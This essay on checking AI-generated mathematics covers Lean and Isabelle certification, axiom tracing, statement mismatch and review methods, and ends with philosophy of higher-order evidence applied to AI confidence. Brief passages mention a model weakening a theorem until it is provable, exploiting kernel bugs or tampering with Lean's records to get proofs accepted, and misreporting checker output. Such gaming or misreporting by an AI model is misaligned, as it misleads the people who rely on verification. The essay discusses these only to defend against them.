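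How much contrary evidence a scientific consensus can withstand depends on how its supporting evidence was produced. Starting from even odds, five independent experiments with a likelihood ratio of 16 each make the accepted view about a million times more likely than its rival. One contrary experiment of the same quality reduces the odds to about 65,000 to 1, so the sensible conclusion is that the new experiment went wrong. If all five experiments relied on the instrument with the 1% chance of a fault, the odds were never better than 100 to 1. A single contrary result from a different instrument would then reduce them to about 6 to 1 at most. The next step would be to test the shared instrument.

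## What each kind of check establishes

Substituting numbers into a formula can settle a claim in minutes, whereas a favorable review shows only that a reader found no mistake. The checks below are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest. This order assumes each check tests the statement people care about, which is the hardest thing to guarantee.

### Substituting a counterexample

A counterexample such as Alpöge's map must meet every condition of a conjecture and violate its conclusion. If exact arithmetic confirms both, the conjecture as written is false, no matter who found the counterexample or how.

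Some counterexamples need more care because the numbers are not exact. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and try to settle them, mainly to see how well it predicts its own success. One of the conjectures was that a certain weighted surface area stays below 2 for every convex body in any number of dimensions. The model's counterexample is a cube. For a nine-dimensional cube whose coordinates run from −12/5 to 12/5, the area is

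18 × e^(−36/25) × erf(6/5)⁸ ≈ 2.011

where erf is a standard function from statistics. The excess over 2 is only about half a percent, and the eighth power magnifies any rounding error in erf. The safe method is to round every factor down. With 0.2369 for the exponential and 0.9103 for erf, the product is still above 2.01. The formal version of the proof uses cruder lower bounds and still gets more than 2.004.

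A false claim can survive this check if someone tests the conclusion but skips a condition, or tests a misquoted version of the conjecture.

### Running a program end to end

Suppose an AI claims that a program can factor large numbers. Someone else picks two large primes, multiplies them, and gives the program only the product. If the program returns the primes, one multiplication confirms that it worked on that number, without anyone having to judge the method.

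The program may still have had access to the answer, or the number may have had a weakness that most numbers lack. Success at one size also doesn't guarantee success at a larger one. The tester should therefore wait until the author has finished the program, then choose a new number of the size that matters and run the program on an isolated machine.

A program that finds no solution gives weaker evidence than one that finds a solution, because a search that accidentally skips half the cases can print the same "none found" as a complete one. Planting a known solution among the cases tests whether the program detects it.

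### How Lean and Isabelle certify a proof

In Lean, a person or an AI writes instructions such as "simplify this expression." Lean turns them into a complete record of logical steps, and its kernel checks that record against the theorem. Isabelle treats a theorem as a protected kind of data that only its kernel's functions can create, so every automatic method must use those functions to reach its conclusion. In both systems, a bug in the automation or a confused author normally leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the company noze about ten results that OpenAI published that August, describes this as moving trust from the producer to the checker.

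A pass in Lean shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use. The first thing to check is whether any step is unfinished, because an author can write "sorry" in place of a proof and Lean then treats the step as proved. Lean will accept 2 + 2 = 5 this way, though it prints a warning. An added axiom is easier to miss. If a file declares 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom, later theorems can use it without any warning, and the declaration may be in another file, thousands of lines away.

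The command "#print axioms," followed by a theorem's name, traces everything the proof depends on. An ordinary mathematical proof in Lean uses at most three standard axioms:

- propext, which treats two statements as equal if each implies the other
- Classical.choice, which lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection
- Quot.sound, which makes related objects equal once a proof groups them together

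A "sorry" anywhere in the chain appears in this list as "sorryAx," and an invented axiom appears under its own name. noze also warns about "native_decide," a shortcut that relies on Lean's compiler for part of the verification, so the reader has to trust far more code than the kernel. Khaitan and colleagues report that their 13 Lean files, about 13,000 lines, contain none of these and depend only on the standard axioms.

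An AI that writes both the proof and the statement can also weaken the statement until it becomes provable. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, suspects that many newcomers to Lean don't realize how little it means that an AI-written file compiles, and recommends keeping the statements in a separate directory. Lean's Comparator tool can then compare a trusted "challenge" file, which contains the statement with "sorry" in place of a proof, with an untrusted solution file. It checks that the solution proves the same statement using only permitted axioms, and has the kernel check the proof again. A similar tool, SafeVerify, also guards against code that tampers with Lean's record of accepted theorems, according to its entry on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages.

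A search of OpenAI's August 2026 repository finds the word "sorry" because the challenge files use it as a placeholder. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cautions readers not to mistake these placeholders for gaps in the main proofs. Comparator cannot check whether a challenge file states the right theorem.

Kernels can have bugs too. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle's checks had allowed a pair of circular definitions from which one could derive a contradiction, and therefore any statement. The developers of Coq, another proof assistant, keep a public list of bugs this serious. An honest author is unlikely to hit one by accident, but a model that has learned to get proofs accepted by any available means is a bigger concern. The easy defense is to run the same proof through a second kernel that other people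 wrote.

### Whether the formal statement says what its author meant

Formal definitions sometimes differ from ordinary usage. In Lean and Isabelle, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this may prove a different theorem from the one they intended. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because there are no even primes greater than 2.

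The Isabelle proof of the Jacobian counterexample leaves little room for such doubts. Ramos and colleagues represent a polynomial as an expression made of constants, variables, sums, products and powers, and define its derivative by the usual school rules. They then prove that this formal derivative always equals the ordinary derivative from calculus, so a mistake in the rules would have made the proof fail. When n is 0, Isabelle evaluates the n − 1 in the power rule as 0, but the rule also multiplies by n, so the result is still correct.

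From these definitions, Isabelle proves each part of the counterexample, including the main conclusion that no polynomial map undoes Alpöge's map. It also proves the extension to higher dimensions and a version with determinant exactly 1, obtained by dividing the first output by −2. None of these results covers dimension two. A reader has to compare only a few short definitions with a textbook, because Isabelle's kernel checks the rest.

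Most of geometric analysis is harder to state. Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, has no definition of a varifold (a generalized surface) or of mean-curvature flow. Khaitan and colleagues therefore wrote the missing geometric facts into their theorems as named hypotheses, each with a comment citing the informal fact behind it. Such a theorem has the form "if these facts hold, then so does the conclusion." The command "#print axioms" doesn't list these hypotheses, because they are part of the theorem's statement, so its list of axioms can look perfect however much the theorem assumes.

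Sometimes the hypotheses contain the whole difficulty. For a conjecture that a particular curved surface has index four, the model reduced the question to the signs of two expressions, and Lean accepted the reduction. The study still counted the conjecture as open because nobody had proved that the signs were right. In other cases, more work can remove the hypotheses. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, skybrian quotes an essay by a mathematician at Imperial College London who helps maintain Mathlib. The mathematician recalls that the first Lean version of the unit distance disproof, in May 2026, assumed a theorem whose proof takes more than 100 pages. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used the company's Sol model to produce a version that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. The model generated 1.2 million lines of Lean in the process.

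To test whether their formal statements were faithful, Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each Lean statement back into literal English, with instructions to preserve any oddities. A second model then compared the translation with the source statement and listed discrepancies, such as a missing hypothesis or a changed conclusion. This caught two mistakes in an earlier draft. One theorem was missing a change of scale, without which one of its hypotheses was impossible to satisfy, and another was missing part of its conclusion. After corrections, the second model rated all 13 statements faithful.

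Two of those 13, which the study labels L2 and L30, nevertheless failed to answer the intended question. L2 concerns functions f(x, y) that satisfy an equation involving w, the determinant of f's second derivatives raised to a power a. The problem as the team wrote it claimed that, under some further conditions, f must be quadratic for every a outside the range from −2/3 to −1/3. The model chose a = 0 and

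f(x, y) = ½(x² + y²) + x⁴

The determinant is 1 + 12x², which is always positive, and any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1. So w is constant, its derivatives vanish, and the equation holds automatically. Since f contains x⁴, it isn't quadratic. The calculation is correct, but at a = 0 the equation places no restriction on f, and the problem was meant for non-zero values of a.

L30 is the question of whether a varifold that touches a smooth minimal surface to infinite order at a point must lie inside that surface nearby. The model took a flat plane and added parallel planes at heights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with weights e^(−4), e^(−16), e^(−64) and so on. The weights shrink so fast that the contact is of infinite order, yet some of the extra planes are arbitrarily close to the point. The original conjecture covers only varifolds with whole-number weights, which rules out this construction,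 but the team's version omitted that condition.

The faithfulness test missed both problems, evidently because the Lean files matched statements that already lacked the conditions. Comparing a formal statement with a paraphrase can't catch an error in the paraphrase, so the comparison has to be with the original paper. Trying extreme values such as a = 0 is also a quick check. If a famous conjecture fails at once for a trivial reason, someone has probably misstated it. Khaitan and colleagues counted both answers as failures.

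A formal statement can also be correct but narrower than the announcement. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the theorem in Lean, the theorem in the paper and the achievement that its promoters advertise. OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026 is an example. The conjecture is that every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but OpenAI's six papers claim infinitely many (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). OpenAI also gave two separate proofs, and only one had a Lean version when Morrison wrote *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026).

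Authors can make such differences easy to see. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes a table that matches statements in the paper to their Lean counterparts and notes where the two differ. For example, one formal definition requires degree at least 7 where the paper requires 5. This difference is harmless because every graph the paper uses has a larger degree.

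When a statement uses only standard definitions, the comparison can be very fast. The Imperial mathematician received a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a question of Alexander Grothendieck's, refused to read it, and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later a 1,076-line file arrived. Lean code can execute commands on a computer, so the mathematician first checked that the file was safe to run. It then took less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it asserted that a counterexample exists, and that the proof compiled.

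### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, included a disproof of a conjecture that the mathematician Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. It concerns groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. The groups in question have two properties:

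- They are ICC, meaning that each element g other than the identity has infinitely many conjugates (elements of the form hgh⁻¹).
- They have Kazhdan's property (T). Roughly, if such a group acts on a space by rotations and barely moves some arrow, it must leave some non-zero arrow exactly in place.

Every group also gives rise to a von Neumann algebra, an infinite-dimensional analogue of a system of matrices. Connes conjectured that a group with both properties can be recovered from its algebra. A counterexample would be two different groups with both properties and the same algebra.

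J. L. Nielsen argued that OpenAI's construction had two independent failures and that the conjecture "remains open." Nielsen had traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and formalized both objections in Lean with "zero errors and zero sorry," according to the paper's abstract. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted the abstract on September 13.

If Nielsen was right, the formal proof was valid but was about groups that don't refute the conjecture, which is a serious statement mismatch. The kernel couldn't determine whether Nielsen was right. If Nielsen's proofs and OpenAI's both pass with only the standard axioms, they can't contradict each other unless Lean itself is inconsistent, so at least one side must have misdescribed what its formal statements mean.

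The abstract's last sentence is the easiest part to test, because there is a counterexample besides OpenAI's. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, constructs two other groups and proves that they are different, have both properties and share an algebra. Zhou worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, independently of OpenAI's project, and had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. Lean has checked only selected parts of the argument, and *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal mathematics, lists a conditional formalization. The rest is an ordinary written proof that specialists can read. Zhou's proof doesn't use OpenAI's groups, so the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's construction fails.

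OpenAI's *reasoning walkthroughs* also make it possible to test the construction. A small example shows its central idea. Pairs of binary digits can be added digit by digit or with a carry from the first digit to the second. Without a carry, (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (0, 0). With a carry, the sum is (0, 1), and it takes four copies of (1, 0) to get back to (0, 0). Both rules act on the same four pairs and keep all four equally likely. OpenAI uses an infinite version, in which another group, K, acts on the points in the same way under both rules. The resulting algebra depends on the probabilities and K's action but not on the addition rule, so both rules produce the same algebra. The groups differ because only one contains an element of order four. K has no elements of finite order other than the identity, so including it doesn't give the other group an element of order four.

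The two properties still need to be checked. For ICC, the main step is to show that K sends every non-zero element of the added part to infinitely many different elements. In the simplest case, an element is a list of four polynomials in t with coefficients 0 or 1. Adding tⁿ times a non-zero entry to another entry gives a different list for each n. A similar argument covers the remaining elements.

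Property (T) is harder, because adding an infinite commutative part to a group can destroy it. OpenAI's proof reduces to a counting argument. Among lists of four polynomials of bounded degree, about 7/8 are primitive, meaning they have no common factor. Anything that could break property (T) would appear as a linear or quadratic expression in the coefficients. Unless such an expression is zero everywhere, it is non-zero on at least 1/4 of all lists. Only about 1/8 of lists are not primitive, so at least about 1/8 of all lists are primitive and detect the problem, which is 1/7 of the primitive ones. Since K can move any primitive list to any other, a single fixed list detects at least that share, which is the uniform bound the proof needs. With three polynomials, 1/4 of the lists would fail to be primitive, and the count would no longer give a positive bound.

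The argument thus covers everything a counterexample needs, and Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T). Sienicki and Sienicki cite one review of this chapter that judged the construction sound and mainly raised points of notation and exposition. Nielsen's objection was therefore mistaken and did not reveal a mismatch. OpenAI's construction of infinitely many different groups with the same algebra still has less support than the rest of its result, because Zhou's pair doesn't reproduce that infinite family. Weisstein notes in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* that the family answers a further question by Sorin Popa.

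A formal objection, like a formal proof, can concern something other than the object in dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an informal case involving another of OpenAI's ten results, on quantum games. An early audit reported that a condition in the proof was reversed. The condition used a bar over a symbol to denote the probability of failure, but software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the symbol appeared to denote the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it after looking at the original.

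### Review by people

A careful reader, unlike a kernel, can notice that a theorem is trivial or answers the wrong question. How much a favorable review shows depends on what the reviewer examined. The nine mathematicians who wrote a shorter version of the unit distance disproof had to follow the whole argument. One review of OpenAI's sphere-packing result recalculated a central constant, about 0.6044, but did not rederive every estimate.

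Reviewers may also find no error in a proof but disagree about whether it is complete. Two reviewers assessed OpenAI's proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki class this as incomplete verification, which is a more useful label than "approved" or "disputed" because it shows where work remains.

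Readers miss false statements when the surrounding text is fluent. The Imperial mathematician asked Fable and ChatGPT to write an account of a standard theory, read it, and sent the account to the company Logos for formalization. Logos' tool found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims, an error the mathematician had missed. A disputed step can now be formalized quickly too. In June 2026, three AI systems formalized a result on unit distances in one working day, according to its entry on Reservoir (2026).

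Later research sometimes provides better evidence for a result than another reading of its proof. One of OpenAI's results is that a certain lattice problem is hard to solve even approximately, to within a factor of n^(1/400). Sienicki and Sienicki report that Song has since proved hardness for the much larger factor n^(1/8−ε). If the two papers define the problem in the same way, OpenAI's conclusion follows from Song's theorem even if OpenAI's proof is flawed.

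### Review by other instances of the same model

A second instance of a model can catch random slips, such as a dropped sign. But it has the same training as the first, so it may accept the same faulty step. Khaitan and colleagues accepted a solution only after a separate instance had checked its hypotheses, calculations and scope. The original count of solved problems still included L2 and L30, even though their flaw was one of scope.

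Showing the reviewer the original argument makes shared mistakes more likely, because the reviewer can follow the same reasoning. A blind re-derivation, in which an instance receives only the statement and tries to prove it, gives stronger evidence. Using a different model gives stronger evidence still, particularly if its task is to refute the claim. A label such as "reviewed" may not mean peer review. noze points out that OpenAI's repository marked its August results as "agent-reviewed," meaning that AI agents had reviewed them but peer review had not yet begun.

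### Numerical tests

Numerical tests show that a claim holds in the cases tested, but they don't prove that it holds in any others. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41².

Numerical checks have a further weakness when the claim is an inequality. A quantity may be positive at every tested point but shrink toward zero at the edge of the range. Khaitan and colleagues saw this in some of the model's failed attempts, where numerical margins that had looked safe vanished in extreme cases.

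For some claims, a random test comes close to proof. One example is the claim that the determinant of Alpöge's map is −2 everywhere. The three outputs have degrees 7, 6 and 4, and each slope has a degree at least one lower than its output, so the determinant has degree at most 6 + 5 + 3 = 14. If the claim were false, the determinant plus 2 would be a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 14. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if a tester chooses each coordinate at random from N whole numbers, the chance that this polynomial is zero at the chosen point is at most 14/N. With N = 14 million, a false claim has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing a single exact calculation. The guarantee depends on exact arithmetic, random choice and a known limit on the degree, and few numerical tests have all three.

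### Closing the gaps

| Check | What it leaves open | Cheapest way to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting a counterexample | Whether the tested statement is the intended conjecture | Test every condition in the original paper, using exact arithmetic |
| Running a program end to end | Whether the program had the answer or works only on some inputs | Have someone else choose a fresh input and run it on an isolated machine |
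| Formal proof | Added axioms, assumed facts, kernel bugs and statement mismatch | Run "#print axioms" and Comparator, then compare the statement and its definitions with the original paper |
| Review by people | Steps that reviewers skipped or took on trust | Ask reviewers to list what they checked, and formalize the doubtful steps |
| Review by other instances of the same model | Mistakes that the instances share | Give a different model only the statement and ask it to prove or refute it |
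| Numerical tests | Untried cases and margins that shrink to zero | Use exact arithmetic at random points where a degree limit is available; otherwise prove a lower bound on the margin |

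## Whether doubt about one's own reasoning should weaken a proof

If a proof is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. But a person or AI system may have reason to doubt that their proof is valid, for instance because many of their earlier proofs contained mistakes. Philosophers disagree about whether this should make them less confident when the proof is in fact valid. The answer affects what an AI system should do with a correct result that nobody has checked yet.

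### Hume's argument

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his 1739 *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume accepts that the rules of mathematics are certain but points out that people make mistakes in applying them. How far someone should trust a proof therefore depends on how often their reasoning has failed before and how complicated the proof is. In this way, Hume says, all knowledge "degenerates into probability." He says that no mathematician fully trusts a new proof at first. The mathematician's confidence grows each time he goes over the proof, grows more when his friends approve, and is highest when the whole learned world agrees.

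Hume argues that doubt about long calculations extends to their shortest steps. His example is a merchant's accounts. Nobody thinks the total of a long column of figures is certain, yet adding it up is only a series of additions of two numbers. If each addition were certain, the total would be too, so Hume infers that even the simplest sum is only very probable. In modern terms, if each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, a thousand independent steps have about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

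Hume then argues that a judgment about one's own reliability is also fallible, so it needs correcting by a second judgment, which needs correcting by a third, and so on forever. Each correction takes away a little confidence, and Hume concludes that in the end none should remain. He didn't think anyone could live by this conclusion, because people by nature can't help judging, just as they can't help breathing. After the first step or two, the reflections also become too strained to affect what people believe. This explains why people keep their beliefs but doesn't show whether they are justified in keeping them.

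Later readers judged the argument harshly. The philosopher David Stove, quoted in *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius." Part of the usual reply is that an endless series of reductions need not add up to a total loss. If the first doubt lowers confidence by 5 percentage points, the next by 2.5, the next by 1.25 and so on, the total loss is only 10 points.

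Doubt about an estimate need not lower it. Suppose a mathematician estimates that 90% of her proofs are correct, then admits that the true figure could equally well be 85% or 95%. The chance that her next proof is correct is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95, which is still 90%. Her doubts should lower her confidence only if they suggest that her first estimate was too high. Similarly, a user who asks an AI "Are you sure?" ten times without giving a reason gives it no more ground for doubt than a user who asks once.

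The reply leaves Hume's starting point intact. De Pierris's *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning* treats the regress as a corollary of this earlier, more interesting argument about deduction. The modern dispute is also about the first step, the inference from "I sometimes make mistakes" to "I should be less sure of this proof."

### Evidence about the reasoner

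Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is, rather than about the subject. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a hospital doctor who learns from a nurse, after diagnosing a patient, that he has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor becomes less sure of the diagnosis, although he has learned nothing new about the patient.

Another of Christensen's cases involves a proof. A volunteer in an experiment drinks a coffee and gets a practice puzzle: all bulls are fierce, and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, so what must be true? The volunteer correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull, because if he were, he would be a fierce bull. The experimenters then reveal that the coffee contained a drug that ruins this kind of reasoning in 80% of people, who feel normal but almost always give wrong answers. The other 20% are immune. The volunteer has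 seen videos of affected people confidently defending absurd answers.

Christensen thinks the volunteer should become much less confident, even if he happens to be immune. The strict version of the argument runs as follows:

1. The volunteer has good evidence that 80% of people who take the drug reach wrong answers and feel sure of them.
2. Apart from his reasoning about the puzzle, he has no evidence that he is one of the immune 20%.
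3. He can't use that reasoning to show that he is immune. "I can see that my answer is right, so the drug hasn't affected me" is just what the people in the videos said.
4. His confidence should therefore match the chance that someone in his position is right, leaving aside the reasoning in question. That chance is about 20%.
5. An immune volunteer with a valid proof has the same evidence about the drug, so the conclusion applies to him too.

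Step 4 is the most contested. Christensen argues only that the volunteer must set his proof aside to some extent, and reports that people he has asked give answers ranging from 20% confidence to no change. In support, he asks whether the volunteer could reasonably bet a large sum on the answer. If the puzzle had concerned the dose for a critically ill patient, it would be wrong to write the prescription before someone else had confirmed the answer.

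The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* has a similar case. Aisha, a pilot, has strong evidence that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then realizes that she may have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Some philosophers say that she shouldn't be very confident about the fuel, since it would be reckless to fly on. Others reply that hypoxia has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. When a mistake would be fatal, even a 1% doubt is enough reason to check again, so the recklessness of flying on doesn't show that her confidence should fall even to 90%.

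Higher-order evidence is unusual because it can give a person reason to doubt her reasoning without weakening the link between the facts and her conclusion, as ordinary evidence can. Suppose a video convinces jurors that a man named Jocko committed a murder. If they learn that he has an identical twin, the video no longer points to Jocko alone. If a juror instead learns that someone has drugged her, the video is as incriminating as ever, but she can't trust her assessment of it. Higher-order evidence is also unusual because responding to it can mean setting aside good reasons. Christensen calls this "bracketing" and admits that a person who does it may fail to believe what logic or the evidence supports.

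The effect also depends on who is reasoning. A friend who solves the bull puzzle without drinking the coffee has no reason to doubt the answer, even if she knows about the drug. Similarly, an overseer who learns that a model often makes arithmetic mistakes should doubt its counterexample if she is relying only on the model's report, but she need not if she has worked through the counterexample by hand.

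### The case for standing by a valid proof

The opposing view starts from the fact that the premises of the bull puzzle guarantee its answer, regardless of the coffee. Schwarz argues that an ideally rational agent is certain of every logical truth because its beliefs are coherent, not because it has worked through a proof. Evidence that its reasoning is faulty would then be irrelevant. Christensen replies that even a flawless reasoner could receive misleading evidence that it was flawed, and would not be entitled to ignore that evidence just because it was flawless. People and AI systems depend on working through proofs, so they have less excuse for ignoring such evidence.

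Titelbaum gives a more direct argument in *Rationality's Fixed Point*. It starts from a principle most philosophers accept, that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it. Suppose someone's evidence requires her to believe a conclusion but also permits her to think that believing it is irrational. If she does think so, she must either violate the principle by believing the conclusion or fail to believe what her evidence requires. Both are irrational, so her evidence could not have permitted her to think so. Titelbaum generalizes this result into the Fixed Point Thesis, which holds that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves irrational, however misleading the evidence.

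Greg and Ben are equally good at arithmetic and work on the same problem, but only Greg gets it right. According to Titelbaum, Greg should keep his answer when he learns that Ben disagrees. Most people would say that Greg should at least give way to a thousand expert mathematicians. Titelbaum replies that if enough experts could make it rational for Greg to suspend judgment, still more could make it rational for him to believe that the data imply the opposite answer. That would be a false belief about what his evidence requires, which the Fixed Point Thesis rules out, so Titelbaum concludes that no number of experts should change Greg's mind.

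One objection is that Greg can't know that he is the one who got it right. Titelbaum answers that the rule covers what a person should do if they reasoned correctly, and isn't meant to show them whether they did. This is consistent, but it limits the rule's use, because Ben also thinks he reasoned correctly and will follow the same rule and keep his wrong answer. Titelbaum describes the project as evaluating people's beliefs, not advising them. The argument is also compatible with the view that rationality requires people to believe a conclusion only if it follows obviously enough, so it may not apply to a proof of several hundred pages.

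*It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) opposes the Fixed Point Thesis. A belief on any other subject can be rational but mistaken, and it is natural to think the same is true of beliefs about rationality. But this view conflicts with two other claims, that people should believe what they think rationality requires and that rationality's requirements apply to everyone. We must reject at least one of the three, and Titelbaum rejects the view that beliefs about rationality can be rational but mistaken.

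In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014), Maria Lasonen-Aarnio questions how a theory could make room for higher-order evidence at all. It would need two levels of rules, one for what the evidence supports and another for what to do when the reasoning may be flawed. In at least some cases, the correct rules conflict. The volunteer ought to believe that Ferdinand is not a bull, because he has proved it, and also ought to suspend judgment, because he has probably been impaired. A further rule for settling such conflicts would help only if he could trust himself to apply it.

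### When an equal disagrees

Disagreement is a common source of higher-order evidence. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) defines two people as epistemic peers on a question if they know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that someone who disagrees with a peer, and has no more reason to suspect the peer's judgment than their own, should become neutral on the question. Kelly argued that a peer's disagreement does not by itself make it irrational for someone who has examined the evidence thoroughly to keep their view.

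Christensen and Adam Elga take a position closer to Sidgwick's. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in past disagreements, and neither is unusually tired or drunk. Christensen says each friend should now consider the two answers about equally likely. This is an instance of the equal weight view, according to which a person should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own.

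The view depends on an independence condition. The first person must set aside their own calculation when deciding how far to trust the friend. Otherwise they could reason, "The answer is $43, she said $45, so she made the mistake," and dismiss anyone who disagreed with them. Elga puts the condition in terms of probability. The person should ask what probability they would have given, before doing the sum, to being right if the two of them disagreed.

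Elga also argues against favoring oneself. Suppose a person is 70% sure of being right every time they disagree with a peer. After a hundred disagreements they would expect to have been right in about 70, and would conclude that they are the better judge. But they would have no evidence for this except their own opinions. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, accepts that this refutes a general policy of favoring one's own side. The argument doesn't refute the idea that whoever actually reasoned well has better grounds for confidence.

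Suppose one friend says $43 and the other says $450, which is more than the whole bill. Nobody thinks the first friend should treat the two answers as equally likely. Elga can explain this without abandoning equal weight, because before doing the sum, the first friend would have said that an obviously crazy answer from the other was probably wrong. Kelly's simpler explanation is that the first friend knows the total, and that knowledge outweighs anyone's opinion. Bogardus (2009) finds Christensen's and Elga's explanations of such cases unsatisfactory and instead distinguishes between knowing something from a report and knowing it by direct acquaintance.

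Whichever explanation is right, anyone can see that $450 is absurd without dividing the bill, because a share can't be larger than the total. An expert who rejected the Jacobian counterexample after seeing the two points substituted into it would be in much the same position as the friend who said $450.

Kelly's later position, the total evidence view, falls between equal weight and his earlier view. He objects that under equal weight, the original evidence stops mattering. If one person gives a claim an 80% chance and a peer gives it 20%, equal weight requires both to move to 50%, whether the evidence strongly supports the claim or strongly opposes it. It also implies that two peers who misread the evidence in the same direction can make their mistake reasonable by sharing their conclusions. In one of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports 30% confidence, but one peer arrives at 70% and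 the other at 90%. On the equal weight view, it is rational for them to settle on 80%.

But Kelly now also thinks that a peer's disagreement should usually lower a person's confidence somewhat, even if that person judged the evidence correctly. A mathematician working alone finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture. A colleague studies it carefully and says it is unsound. Other colleagues, consulted separately, say the same, and eventually the whole field rejects it. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for the mathematician to remain practically certain. If the first colleague's verdict deserved no weight, she could dismiss each later one the same way, even after the whole field had rejected the proof. Still, a valid proof is about as strong as evidence gets, and one colleague's failure to appreciate it should not cancel that evidence.

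Christensen told the magazine 3:16 that he should lose confidence in a conclusion if a colleague who is much better at logic accepted his premises but rejected the conclusion. An AI system whose proof surprises a leading specialist is often in this situation, at least until the specialist has read the proof or someone has checked it.

### One proof before and after a check

Suppose an AI system has written a short, valid proof that nobody has checked. Four in five of its past proofs at this level of difficulty contained a mistake, and it was as sure of those as of the correct ones.

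On the strict version of Christensen's argument, the system should be about 20% confident. Rereading the proof won't help if the system also approves of its bad proofs when it rereads them. On Titelbaum's view, it should be certain, or nearly so, if the steps are plain enough. On Kelly's total evidence view, the right figure is somewhere in between, but there is no formula for finding it. Lasonen-Aarnio's puzzle applies in full, because under one rule the system should believe its proof and under another it should suspend judgment.

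In practice, these views support much the same next step, getting the proof checked. The system can't tell on its own whether this proof is one of its good ones, and a check is just as useful to others even if the system's belief is justified. Even on Titelbaum's view, the system has no reason to refuse a check.

Now suppose someone else runs a formal version through a proof assistant and compares its statement with the original. This check passes every correct proof and 1% of flawed ones. Out of 100 such proofs, the 20 correct ones all pass, as do an average of 0.8 of the 80 flawed ones. The strict version of Christensen's argument now gives about 96% confidence, and a check that passed only one flawed proof in a thousand would give 99.6%. Titelbaum's answer hardly changes, and Kelly's must lie between the two. Most of the disagreement has disappeared because the system no longer has to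 rely on its own reasoning to know that the proof is valid. Hume's merchants used a similar remedy when they organized their accounts so that the structure itself guarded against error, whatever the accountant's skill.

The remedy works only if the check doesn't depend on the impaired reasoner. Christensen considers a scientist who decides on Sunday what a result would show and learns on Monday that someone has drugged her coffee. She could rely on Sunday's decision if she were certain what it was, but she can't be certain if the drug may also distort her memory. An AI system may likewise formalize the wrong statement or misreport the proof assistant's output, so another party should compare the formal statement with the intended one and read the output directly.

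The first of three remaining differences is what to believe when no outside check is available, as with a long informal argument or a claim about the physical world. Answers in these cases still range from 20% to near certainty. The lower figure is usually safer, because a mistaken system that follows Titelbaum's rule will be confidently wrong.

Experts may also keep rejecting a proof after it has passed a formal check. If Kelly's lonely mathematician had such a proof, Titelbaum would tell her to stand by it. A follower of the independence condition would first ask how often experts turn out to be right when they reject a formally checked proof. Their track record would usually favor her too, but considering it gives her a reason to ask whether the experts have noticed that the formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem.

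Finally, the two sides judge past behavior differently. If an AI system drops a correct proof because its record is poor, Titelbaum would say it made a rational mistake. Christensen would say it responded as well as it could, though its belief fell short of an ideal. An assessor who penalizes systems whenever they drop a correct proof for this reason may reward them for ignoring evidence of their own errors. It would be fairer to ask whether the system tried to get the proof checked first.

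### Whether copies of one model are peers

Copies of one AI model given the same material have the same evidence and the same abilities, so they fit Kelly's definition of peers better than any two people do. It might therefore seem that a thousand copies that accept a proof should outweigh a few human specialists who doubt it.

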